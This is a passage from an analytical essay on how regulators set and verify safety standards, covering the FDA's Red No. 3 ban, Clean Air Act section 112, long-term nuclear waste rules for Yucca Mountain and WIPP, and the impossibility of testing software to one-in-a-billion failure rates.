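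The dye stayed in food for another 37 years. In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned for a ban, and on January 15, 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it was revoking the authorization "as a matter of law". The tumours had appeared in male rats given high doses, through a mechanism that TechTarget's *FDA bans Red No. 3 in food and ingested drugs* (2025) describes as specific to rats and unlikely to affect people. The clause did not require the agency to find a risk to human health, and Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization for the Use of FD&C Red No. 3* (2025) stresses that it had found none. The FDA (2025) order gave manufacturers until January 15, 2027 to remove the dye from food and until January 18, 2028 to remove it from medicines that people swallow.

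## The Clean Air Act's ample margin of safety

Congress had banned carcinogenic food additives outright, but it gave regulators more discretion over toxic air pollutants. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 covered "hazardous" air pollutants, meaning those that contribute to deaths or severe illness. The EPA's administrator had to publish a list of these pollutants and limit emissions of each from factories and other fixed sources. Each limit had to provide, in the administrator's judgment, "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". The section included no figure for the risk that could remain and no reference to cost.

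The margin of safety came from engineering, as Thompson explains in *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*. An engineer who knows that a cable snaps at ten tonnes may rate it for two, leaving a margin of eight. This works because the breaking load has been measured. For most carcinogens, nobody has found a dose below which exposure does no harm, and in 1975 the EPA took the position that it should assume no such dose existed unless there was strong evidence that one did. Read literally, the Act's requirement of an "ample margin of safety" then seemed to require zero emissions.

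Regulators estimated the risk at low doses by drawing a straight line down from the risk at high doses. Suppose lifetime exposure to 100 parts per million of a gas gives one worker in ten cancer. The line puts the risk at one in 1,000 for 1 part per million and one in a million for 1 part per billion, and it reaches zero only at zero exposure. To check the one-in-a-million figure directly, by the rule of three, researchers would have to follow about three million exposed people and find no cases of cancer, which people also get for other reasons. In the leading opinion on section 112, *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Bork (1987) pointed out that the risk at the low end of such a line comes from "the rules of arithmetic" and not from evidence of harm.

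The Senate had proposed banning all emissions of a listed pollutant unless evidence at a hearing showed that some emissions would not be hazardous, so safety had to be proved. Graham (1985) records in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* that the Senate committee expected the ban to cover only a few substances, and that it mentioned asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium. Negotiators from the two houses replaced the ban with the "ample margin" wording. They also loosened the definition of a hazardous pollutant from one that "causes or will cause" serious harm to one that "may cause" it, so the section could cover dozens of suspected carcinogens.

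### Vinyl chloride and asbestos

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, was the first hard case. The EPA took almost three years to limit it after the discovery that it causes cancer in people. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer quoted in Mendeloff's *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), attributed the delay to the agency's reluctance either to flout the literal meaning of section 112 or to close the industries involved.

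In 1975 the agency set out two possible readings of the Act. The first required it to prohibit all emissions, which could shut down an entire industry to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions". The second allowed it to require the best available control technology if a ban would cause widespread closures at a cost grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The agency chose the second reading and issued the rule in October 1976.

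The EPA estimated that emissions from uncontrolled plants would cause between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. The rule would cut emissions by 95%, leaving at most about one case a year. Over a 70-year life, the average risk would be no more than about 15 in a million, although people living next to a plant would face a higher risk. The agency could have used these estimates to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, but it did not, nor did it explain how that risk related to an "ample margin of safety".

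The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued on the ground that section 112 ruled out any consideration of cost. The case settled in 1977, when the EPA agreed to propose lowering the limit from 10 parts per million to 5, with an eventual goal of zero. The agency took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in January 1985, calling some of the costs unreasonable and saying that no technology had been shown to do consistently better than the existing rule required. The statute still called for an "ample margin of safety," but for vinyl chloride the EPA was in effect reading that phrase to mean whatever good equipment could achieve.

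Asbestos revealed a different gap between what the law required and what anyone could measure. The EPA thought that harmless levels of exposure probably existed but did not know what they were. It also had no practicable way to measure the fibres that escape when a crew demolishes a building. It therefore limited visible emissions and prescribed working methods. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the rule because it read section 112 as allowing only numerical emission limits. Congress had to amend the section so that the EPA could prescribe equipment or working methods where a numerical limit was not feasible.

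### Why the agency avoided listing

Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose limits and another 180 to make them final. Anyone could sue to enforce these deadlines. The agency could avoid setting limits only by finding that the substance was "clearly" not hazardous, which Graham thought practically impossible to prove. Since the final standard might have to be zero, listing a carcinogen could require the agency to adopt, within a year, a standard that would close an industry.

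The decision to list a substance, however, was discretionary. Section 112 set no deadline for listing and did not specify how much evidence was needed. An administrator who doubted that the consequences of listing were sensible could comply with the law by continuing to study the substance.

The EPA listed asbestos, beryllium and mercury after a fairly simple judgment about how severe their effects were and how many cases people had reported. By the early 1980s it wanted a full health assessment covering every known effect, even when the evidence on cancer alone would have justified listing. Each assessment took one to two years to draft and cost between $68,000 and $320,000, and review by the agency's outside scientific advisers took another three to six months. The EPA had identified 37 priority pollutants in 1977. By June 1983 it had begun assessments of 19 of them, and its advisers had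 approved two in writing.

The figures below up to early 1985 come from Graham's history. The last row is based on *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992), which counts standards for only seven substances in two decades.

| Period | Pollutants newly listed | Pollutants with first final standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 to 1976 | Asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride | The same four |
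| 1977 to 1980 | Benzene, radionuclides, arsenic | None |
| 1981 to early 1983 | None | None |
| 1983 to early 1985 | Coke oven emissions | Benzene, for some sources |
| 1985 to 1990 | None | Radionuclides, arsenic |

In 1985 the EPA also announced that it intended to list nine more substances, including chloroform, cadmium and ethylene oxide. Announcing this did not start the deadlines that listing would have started, and none of the nine had a standard by 1990.

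This is selective application. It can occur only when a finding automatically triggers a severe consequence and whoever makes the finding has discretion over it. (A company that decides for itself whether its AI model has crossed a capability threshold has a similar reason not to declare it.) Environmental groups understood the problem and, according to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, pressed the EPA to list many more substances, in exchange for which they would accept limits based on the best available technology. These groups had the strongest legal argument for limits of zero, but they were willing to give it up for wider coverage.

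### The 1987 ruling

When the EPA withdrew its vinyl chloride proposal in 1985, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another advocacy group, sued. It argued that section 112 allowed the EPA to consider only health, so the agency had to set a limit of zero if it was uncertain what level was safe. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the agency on cost and feasibility, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986). The court then reheard the case en banc, with eleven judges. Bork, who had written the panel's opinion, also wrote the en banc opinion, which rejected both sides' readings of section 112.

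The court disagreed with the NRDC and held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, following a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene in workplaces. Congress had also considered the Senate's near-total ban and dropped it. The EPA said that zero emissions of such pollutants would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and most mining. The court could not believe that Congress had intended this without any member mentioning it.

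The agency's position fared no better. At the hearing, the judges asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. The court concluded that the EPA had put technology in the place of health as its main consideration, and told it to work in two steps:

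1. Decide what level of emissions is "safe", meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable, by looking only at health. If no level is acceptable, the limit must be zero.
2. Set the limit at that level or below it, to provide the ample margin. Here the agency may consider scientific uncertainty, cost and what technology can achieve.

Suppose the EPA judges 10 parts per million to be safe. If plants can reach 4 at a reasonable cost, the EPA may set the limit at 4. If they cannot get below 20, they must still meet 10 or shut down. Under the agency's old reading, a limit of 20 could have been lawful.

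That same year, the court strictly enforced the food law's zero-risk rule for carcinogenic dyes. It treated the two statutes differently because section 112 left the level of safety to the administrator's "judgment" and the food law did not. The Clean Air Act ruling replaced a demand that no laboratory could satisfy with one that an agency could meet with a risk estimate and a reasoned decision.

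The court declined to say how much risk was acceptable. Benzene was the first carcinogen that the EPA regulated after the ruling, and Travis (1988) reports that the agency proposed four values for acceptable risk. In its final benzene rule of 1989, the EPA settled on a presumption that a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person. In the second step, it would try to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

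### Technology first, risk later

The following year Congress rewrote section 112. It named 189 hazardous pollutants in the statute, so the EPA largely no longer had to decide which pollutants to list. The agency then had to set standards for each industry that emitted them, starting from what the cleanest plants already achieved. For existing plants in most industries, the minimum was the average performance of the best 12%. *Major Titles of the 1990 Clean Air Act* records that by July 1992 the EPA had published an initial list of 174 kinds of industrial source that these standards might cover.

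Even the trigger became easy to measure, and an inspector can check it without assessing cancer risk. A plant counts as a "major source" if it can emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination, according to the text in AirKnowledge's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Handout*.

The second stage kept the old wording. Eight years after setting a technology standard, the EPA must review the risk that remains. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the agency must decide whether to tighten the standard to provide "an ample margin of safety", using the method Congress referred to in the 1989 benzene rule. Congress had formally replaced the standard that applied first with a weaker one, but in practice the change almost certainly strengthened protection, because the EPA had applied the stricter standard to only seven substances.

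The EPA has been slow to review remaining risk. In 2017, in *California Communities Against Toxics v. Pruitt*, a federal court ordered it to finish overdue reviews for 20 industries. The agency has not treated a risk of one in a million as a limit. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to leave the standards for a large group of chemical plants unchanged, although the most exposed neighbours faced a risk of about one in 10,000.

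That decision depended on what toxicologists knew at the time. In 2016 the EPA's scientists concluded that ethylene oxide, which some of these plants emit, was dozens of times more potent as a carcinogen than earlier estimates had suggested. In April 2024 the agency tightened the standards to provide the ample margin the law requires, and it expected the new rule to cut the number of people near the plants with an elevated cancer risk by 96%. In July 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of the plants for two years beyond the rule's deadlines, which moved their main deadline for ethylene oxide from 2026 to 2028. He used a national security exemption that, as Graham's account shows, was already in the original section 112. To invoke it, he declared that the technology needed to meet the standard was not available.

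### Did strictness cause the inaction?

John Dwyer's *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) used section 112 as its main example of a law that is "more symbolic than functional". In Dwyer's account, legislators take credit for voting for a risk-free environment but leave an agency to decide how much risk people will bear. The agency cannot carry out the command as written, so it delays or finds a way around it. He argued that the members of Congress who drafted the 1970 Act knew some of its provisions had little chance of taking effect.

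John Mendeloff gave a more economic explanation in a 1981 article and then in a 1988 book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation*. He argued that overregulation causes underregulation at OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Strict rules provoke lawsuits, so the agency gathers more proof for each rule and completes fewer. Politicians who tolerate a few very expensive rules would also oppose hundreds of them. Mendeloff suggested issuing five standards a year that each cut exposure by half instead of one that cuts it by 95%. If the hazards are equally large and risk is proportional to exposure, the five standards would remove about 2.6 times as much risk.

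The article cites estimates that OSHA's standards cost $20.2 million per cancer death prevented for arsenic, $18.9 million for benzene, $4.5 million for coke ovens and $3.5 million for acrylonitrile. Studies of the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs implied a value of $200,000 to $5 million per death prevented. Since the last increment of control usually costs the most, even the two cheaper standards may have gone too far by that measure. The acrylonitrile standard, which had not pushed exposure to the lowest feasible level, was the only major OSHA health rule that industry did not challenge in court.

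These figures support the claim that some rules were too strict, but they provide little evidence that strictness prevented other rules. Mendeloff himself called the empirical case for that step "much weaker". Strict regulation of a large hazard, however, could prevent deaths at low cost. The asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 per death prevented and accounted for almost 90% of the cancers that the five standards were expected to prevent.

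In reply to Dwyer, *Defending Overstatement* (Giovinazzo, 2006) agrees that the EPA cannot carry out parts of the Clean Air Act as written, but argues that Congress knew this and overstated its demands on purpose. Industry and a reluctant agency would fight any costly rule, so Congress removed their excuses. If a law lets an agency weigh cost and feasibility before it acts, opponents can argue about both indefinitely, whereas a law that ignores cost and feasibility can force companies to develop controls that do not exist yet and gives citizens something definite to enforce in court.

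Giovinazzo's main example is section 109, which covers common pollutants such as ozone and soot and requires air quality standards with an "adequate margin of safety". By 1977 Congress had learned that most of these pollutants have no clear safe level either. A House committee admitted that the assumption of a safe level "appears to be false", yet Congress kept the wording. In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. Giovinazzo thinks the agency must be considering cost anyway, since nothing else explains why it doesn't set the standards at zero. He thinks the arrangement still works because the agency has a firm duty to act and some freedom in how it does so.

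Section 112 had this backwards. The agency could choose whether to act by listing a pollutant, and faced the severe demand only after it did. Giovinazzo's theory therefore predicts the same failure that Dwyer criticised, but attributes it more to where the agency had discretion than to how strict the standard was.

The record supports half of the claim about courts. The EPA issued its final standards for asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a court order. It regulated vinyl chloride under constant legal pressure, listed benzene after the same group petitioned it, and proposed limits for radionuclides and arsenic because courts ordered it to. Without lawsuits, the EPA might have issued hardly any standards. But the lawsuits worked mainly for pollutants that the EPA had already listed, or that Congress had told it in 1977 to decide on by a fixed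 date. For most of the 37 priority pollutants, the EPA had no duty that a court could enforce.

There is less evidence that section 112 forced new technology. The vinyl chloride rule achieved its 95% reduction with the best equipment then available, and the EPA never adopted the goal of zero emissions that might have pushed industry further. The rule's history therefore doesn't show whether a deadline for reaching zero would have produced better controls or closed the plants.

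Politics explains part of the inaction. Under Anne Gorsuch, whom President Reagan appointed in 1981, the EPA listed no pollutants and proposed no standards under section 112 in about two years. But the Carter administration, which environmental groups had expected to help them, issued no final standards either. Graham blames the design of the section because five administrators with different politics all failed to make it work. Scientific doubt is not a sufficient explanation, because the EPA took seven years after listing benzene to issue the first benzene standard, even though benzene was known to cause leukaemia. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, also blame a basic dispute over which factors the EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. A standard with a stated number, even a very strict one, would have avoided this vagueness.

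Regulation expanded greatly after Congress dropped the severe first demand in 1990, which fits the theory. But the same Act also named the pollutants and set new deadlines, and either change could have increased the number of standards by itself. The later reviews separate the causes a little better. For these, the EPA has a fixed list and a legal deadline, and it must provide an ample margin of safety under a method that tolerates some risk. It still missed the deadlines for years, until groups sued.

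## Nuclear waste: proving safety over 10,000 years

Regulators estimated the risks of dyes and air pollutants by extrapolating from high doses to low ones. For nuclear waste they also have to extrapolate over time, beyond the roughly 5,000 years of recorded human history. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-129, which has a half-life of seventeen million years, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the leading court decision on the subject.

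In 1982 Congress decided that the federal government would bury this waste deep underground and divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Energy (DOE) would choose a site and build the repository, the EPA would set the safety standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would decide whether the repository met them. In 1987 Congress told DOE to study only Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The plan was to put up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in tunnels 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. A second site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, takes nuclear weapons waste that contains plutonium and similar elements.

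Nobody can test a repository by running it for 10,000 years. The NRC's *Disposal of High Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001), the licensing rule for Yucca Mountain, mentions 50 years of operation and 50 of monitoring as a likely timetable. If nothing leaked in those 100 years, the zero-failure bound on the chance of a leak would still be about 3% a year, and at that rate a leak would be almost certain within two centuries. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes a constant failure rate. Metal containers corrode, so a century without leaks is poor evidence that they will still hold after nearly 10,000 years.

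### From geology to a dose

The main evidence therefore comes from a performance assessment, a set of linked computer models that project how much radiation would reach people. The EPA (2008) describes how DOE must begin one, and the rest follows from what the models have to calculate:

1. Analysts list every feature, event and process that could affect the site, such as faults, earthquakes and corrosion. The list is deliberately broad at this stage.
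2. They remove anything with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening in a given year, and anything that would not significantly change the results.
3. They model what remains: how water reaches the containers, when the containers fail, how the waste dissolves, and how groundwater carries it to a well.
4. They give each uncertain quantity, such as a corrosion rate, a range of possible values with a probability attached to each.
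5. They run the models many times, drawing new values each time. Each run is one possible future, with its own dose for every year.
6. For each year, they take the average dose across all the runs and compare it with the legal limit.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs give a dose of 2 millirem in some year and the other 100 give 80. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources.) The average is 9.8, so the repository meets a limit of 15 even though the dose in one possible future in ten is more than five times the limit. If those 100 runs gave 200 millirem instead, the average would be 21.8 and the repository would fail.

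Some inputs are conventions. DOE calculates the dose to a hypothetical person who lives about 18 kilometres south of the repository, in the direction the groundwater flows, and has the habits of people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley today. DOE must vary geology, water flow and climate but hold society, technology and human biology constant. The National Academy of Sciences had advised that nobody could predict human activity more than a few hundred years ahead. It had also found no scientific way to estimate the chance of someone drilling into the waste by accident, so the rules stipulate one borehole and require DOE to calculate the result.

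Even the physical inputs can be very uncertain. Published estimates of the chance that a volcano disrupts the repository ranged from about one in a million per year to about one in two billion per year. Over a million years, disruption is more likely than not under the higher estimate and has a chance of about one in 2,000 under the lower one.

### "Assurance" and "expectation"

US regulators ask for "reasonable assurance" that reactors are safe. In a case the U.S. Supreme Court (1961) decided, the government had let a company start building a reactor about 35 miles from Detroit, but the company could not operate it until a final report showed "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would not endanger the public.

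In 1985, the EPA wrote its general rule for nuclear waste repositories, 40 CFR part 191. It asked only for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, because its outside scientific advisers doubted that anyone could demonstrate this over such long periods. Under the rule's main requirement, a repository must have less than one chance in 10 of releasing more than a set quantity of radioactive material over 10,000 years, and less than one in 1,000 of releasing ten times that quantity. The EPA chose the quantities so that a repository holding 100,000 metric tons would cause no more than 1,000 fatal cancers over the period, an average of one every ten years.

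In 2001 the agency used the phrase again in 40 CFR part 197, its separate rule for Yucca Mountain. Section 197.14, in the text published by the EPA (2013), defines a reasonable expectation as the NRC being satisfied, on the full record, that the repository will comply. It lists four characteristics:

- It requires less than absolute proof, which is "impossible to attain" because long-term performance is uncertain.
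- It accounts for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections.
- It does not leave important quantities out of the analysis merely because they are hard to measure precisely.
- It concentrates on the full range of defensible values, and not only on extreme ones.

The EPA (2001) explained the choice in the preamble to the rule. A reactor is an engineered system that runs for decades, so its operators can check the projections against what happens and correct mistakes. Nobody will be able to do this for a sealed repository, and the agency did not want to "hold out the prospect" of more proof than anyone could obtain.

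The EPA also worried about how analysts would behave. It told the NRC that people had come to associate "reasonable assurance" with choosing the worst-case value for every important quantity. If five independent quantities each have a 5% chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all five are that bad is about three in ten million. A licensing decision based on that combination would concern a future that will almost certainly not happen, and would in effect tighten the dose limit without a formal decision to do so. Worst-case assumptions can also give false reassurance, because analysts who do not understand a process may choose a "worst case" that isn't the worst.

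The third reason was that regulators had experience with "reasonable expectation". The EPA had already certified WIPP under it, and a federal appeals court had upheld the phrase in 1987. No regulator had approved a deep repository under "reasonable assurance".

Critics replied that the new phrase would allow weaker science. The EPA denied it, but its proposed version of section 197.14 had encouraged the suspicion by describing reasonable expectation as "less stringent" than the test for nuclear power plants. The final version dropped those words. In the preamble, the EPA wrote that the approach was "necessarily" less stringent than reactor licensing, in the sense that nobody could confirm the projections, but that it did not require less rigorous proof. The two statements are just about compatible if the first is about how much certainty is available and the second is about how hard DOE must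 work to get it.

The NRC had proposed to keep "reasonable assurance" for Yucca Mountain, but in its final rule it adopted the EPA's phrase for the period after closure and kept "reasonable assurance" for the decades of operation before it. It insisted that "reasonable assurance" had never required using extreme values, or comparing the limit with the 95th percentile of the projected doses instead of the average. The commission's older rule for repositories in general gives this some support. FindLaw's *Purpose and nature of findings* shows that the older rule required "reasonable assurance" but already let DOE take "uncertainties and gaps in knowledge" into account. In the new rule, the NRC says more bluntly that proof that a repository will perform as required "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word".

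### Nevada's two challenges

Nevada, which did not want the repository, challenged both agencies' rules in the D.C. Circuit. It complained, among other things, that the NRC had replaced a tested standard with a "vague" one. The commission answered that there was "no consequential difference" between the two phrases, and its lawyer confirmed at the hearing that they were identical in substance. Nevada said that this concession satisfied it, so the court did not rule on the point.

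The EPA had devoted pages to explaining why one phrase was better than the other, but the NRC, which would apply the standard, told a court that they meant the same thing. This weakens the case that the wording of a safety standard matters. The NRC's statement isn't conclusive, because the agency was defending its rule and denying any difference was the easiest way to dispose of the complaint. It is also untested, because the NRC has never decided a repository application under either phrase.

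The more concrete provisions probably matter more than the phrase. In the example above, where 900 runs give 2 millirem and 100 give 80, the average meets the limit of 15 but the 95th percentile, at 80, does not. A rule that required "reasonable assurance" and used the average would be easier to satisfy than one that required "reasonable expectation" and used the 95th percentile. Either phrase loses most of its meaning when drafters borrow it for another field, as those of AI bills have done with "reasonable assurance", unless they also say what to measure and how to judge the result.

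The episode is weaker evidence about absolute wording. The NRC saw no difference between the two phrases, but both were moderate standards that already accepted that proof was impossible. It might have treated "guarantee" differently.

Nevada's other challenge, to the 10,000-year cutoff, succeeded. The 2001 rule set a dose limit of 15 millirem a year, but only for the first 10,000 years. After that, DOE only had to calculate the highest dose and publish it in an environmental report. But in 1992 Congress had required the EPA to set standards based on and consistent with the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that there was "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years. It thought the geology at Yucca Mountain was stable enough to assess for about a million years, and that the greatest risk might come only after tens or hundreds of thousands of years.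 It recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk.

The EPA disagreed for several reasons. It used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste, and many other countries used the same period for repositories. A shorter period would focus attention on things people could control, such as container design. Above all, the agency doubted that projections over hundreds of thousands of years were reliable enough to regulate by. While drafting the rule, it had asked what a regulator should conclude if the projected dose 600,000 years from now ranged from 0.1 to 10,000 millirem.

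The court held that the EPA had rejected the Academy's advice outright, when the law required the agency to follow it at least loosely. The court did not decide who was right about the science. It struck down the 10,000-year period in both agencies' rules and told the EPA to write a standard consistent with the advice or ask Congress for permission to depart from it.

The EPA was reasonably concerned about reliability, but it matched the safety promise to the available evidence by leaving out the most dangerous period. The timing of the peak dose depends mostly on when the containers fail, so a repository whose containers lasted 10,000 years could easily meet the dose limit, whatever happened afterwards. The Academy had quoted an earlier study as saying that the time limit "makes compliance rather easy". The Academy also did not see how a calculation that stopped at 10,000 years could support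 a finding that the repository posed no unreasonable risk.

### The million-year rule

The EPA's revised rule, issued in October 2008, limits the average projected dose to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until a million years after closure. The NRC added the second limit to its own licensing rules in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

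The EPA had first proposed a much looser standard for the later period. DOE would compare the median projected dose, instead of the average, with a limit of 350 millirem. The EPA based that limit on the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado. The median doesn't depend on how high the worst doses are, as long as fewer than half of the runs produce them. If 60% of the runs gave 10 millirem and 40% gave 1,000, the median would be 10 and the repository would pass, but the average would be 406, above the limit. Most commenters opposed the 350-millirem limit and many also objected to the median, and the EPA dropped both.

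To justify a higher limit for later times, the EPA tested how fast the uncertainty grows. It modelled a hypothetical repository with an average dose of exactly 15 millirem at 10,000 years, then ran the model forward to the time of the highest dose. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentile doses grew about a hundredfold. The agency concluded that a model looking that far into the future could not reliably distinguish a repository that would deliver 15 millirem from one that would deliver somewhat more.

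But greater uncertainty usually calls for a wider margin of safety, and so for a stricter limit rather than a looser one. Some commenters also objected that uncertainty about the far future should not affect the standard at all. The better defence of 100 millirem is that international bodies already recommend it as the limit for members of the public. This would give people in the far future a level of protection that many governments consider adequate now, though the legal limit on their dose would be almost seven times the limit for people living before the 10,000-year mark.

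The EPA estimated that a dose of 100 millirem a year carries an annual risk of fatal cancer of 5.75 in 100,000. Over 70 years, that dose would give a person a risk of about one in 250, some 40 times the lifetime risk of one in 10,000 that the agency presumed acceptable for the people most exposed to toxic air pollutants. Even at 15 millirem a year, the 70-year risk is about six in 10,000. The agency warned against reading the later limit as a forecast of cancers, because nobody knows how common or curable cancer will be by then.

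DOE would comply if its average met the two limits and the NRC, after examining the data and assumptions behind that average, found the case convincing. Even then, people could receive more than 100 millirem in some of the simulated futures, and in the real one. However, the NRC would rule separately on building the repository, accepting waste, closing the site and ending the licence, with more information each time. Until closure, people could still find mistakes and remove the waste.

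### One site stalled, the other opened

| | Yucca Mountain | WIPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | NRC | EPA |
| Wording for long-term safety | Reasonable expectation | Reasonable expectation |
| Period | 10,000 years, later a million | 10,000 years |
| Individual dose limit per year | 15 millirem, then 100 | 15 millirem |
| Statistical test | The average dose meets the limit | 95% confidence that the average result meets the release limits |
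| Result | No decision on the licence | Certified in 1998, opened in 1999 |

DOE applied for permission to build the Yucca Mountain repository in June 2008. Its models projected average doses of well under 1 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years and about 2 at the later peak, far below both limits. President Obama and Harry Reid of Nevada, the Senate majority leader, had both campaigned against the project. In 2010 DOE tried to withdraw the application, without arguing that the site was unsafe. An NRC licensing board refused to allow it, but Congress stopped funding the project, and the commission suspended the hearing in 2011.

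Two years later the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to spend its remaining money on the review. The commission's staff finished its safety evaluation in January 2015 and found that the design would meet the long-term limits. The staff did not recommend a construction permit, partly because DOE had not secured the land and water rights. The commissioners never ruled on the application. As of 2025 the hearing was still suspended, and the fuel remained at reactor sites around the country.

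WIPP shows that a regulator can reach a decision under "reasonable expectation". The certification criteria, which J. J. Keller reprints, set a specific test of at least 95% statistical confidence that the average result met the release limits. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the figure covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations, which DOE could reduce by running more without learning anything further about the rock. "Reasonable expectation" does not explain why WIPP opened and Yucca Mountain did not, since it applied to both. Local politics is a better explanation. Leaders in Carlsbad, the nearest city to WIPP, had sought the project for its jobs, while Nevada fought Yucca Mountain for decades.

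In February 2014 a drum of waste burst underground at WIPP. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with an organic cat litter, which reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface, and more than 20 workers tested positive for low levels of contamination. The site stopped burying waste for almost three years.

The accident happened during the operating period, when, by the EPA's own reasoning, people can check predictions and correct mistakes. They did both after the drum had burst, at considerable cost. The accident did not disprove the 10,000-year projection, which concerns the repository after DOE has sealed it, but it does weaken confidence in one input to the long-term models, because analysts have to assume that the drums contain what the records list. WIPP began burying waste again in January 2017, and the EPA, which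 must review the certification every five years, renewed it in 2017 and 2022.

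## Software in aircraft, reactors and driverless cars: failure rates too low to test

Promises about the most critical software are no easier to check than a promise that a nuclear waste repository won't leak for 10,000 years. Engineers can run a program repeatedly today, but the promised failure rate is so low that the program could fail at a thousand times that rate and still pass every test that anyone has time to run.

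Unlike a metal part, software doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs arrives, perhaps years later. Code has no equivalent of an engineer's margin of safety, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one.

### Where one in a billion came from

The best-known target in the field allows each critical system on an airliner less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The figure came from dividing up an accident budget, according to Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a British study group that visited Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

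1. Commercial aircraft had about one accident per million flying hours, and the industry wanted new models to be no worse.
2. The certification authorities decided that failures of aircraft systems should cause no more than a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours.
3. An airliner has around a hundred critical systems, so each may cause one catastrophe per billion hours.

Unlike the Delaney Clause, this standard tolerates some risk, and it is based on a level of risk that passengers already accepted. It is also less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a system failing at this rate has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft has a hundred such systems, the standard allows about ten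 crashes in that fleet over the same period, and a target ten times looser would allow about a hundred.

By the zero-failure bound, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per billion hours. One unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years. Under the assumptions of the fleet calculation, 30,000 aircraft, roughly all the airliners in the world, would have to fly with the same system for 30 years. Any change to the program during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier hours.

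### Three ways around the testing problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways around the problem of testing for very low failure rates. They began with the obvious one, testing many copies at once. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. With one copy on test, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and they thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

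Another approach projects a program's failure rate from its debugging history. Testers run the program until it fails, fix the fault and start again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and projects the rate after further fixes. Butler and Finelli applied one to published data on six programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix, 11% after two, and 0.08% after six. But a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about three inputs in a quadrillion (a million billion) to meet the target. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

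This results from the order in which testers find faults, not from the model. They tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found one important exception for programs that rarely have to act, which take less time to test because they have fewer chances to fail. If a program handled one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would fall to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would benefit, since a slow system usually needs longer to process each input. Flight controls don't qualify, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system,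 which may sit idle for months, comes much closer.

Their third candidate was redundancy, which works well for hardware. Three teams write separate programs from one specification, and the computer acts on the majority output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, far less often than any one of the programs would alone.

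All of that improvement depends on the programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testing cannot determine the actual chance, because the testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, and that rate must itself be tiny. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Under independence, the system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If the programs instead failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

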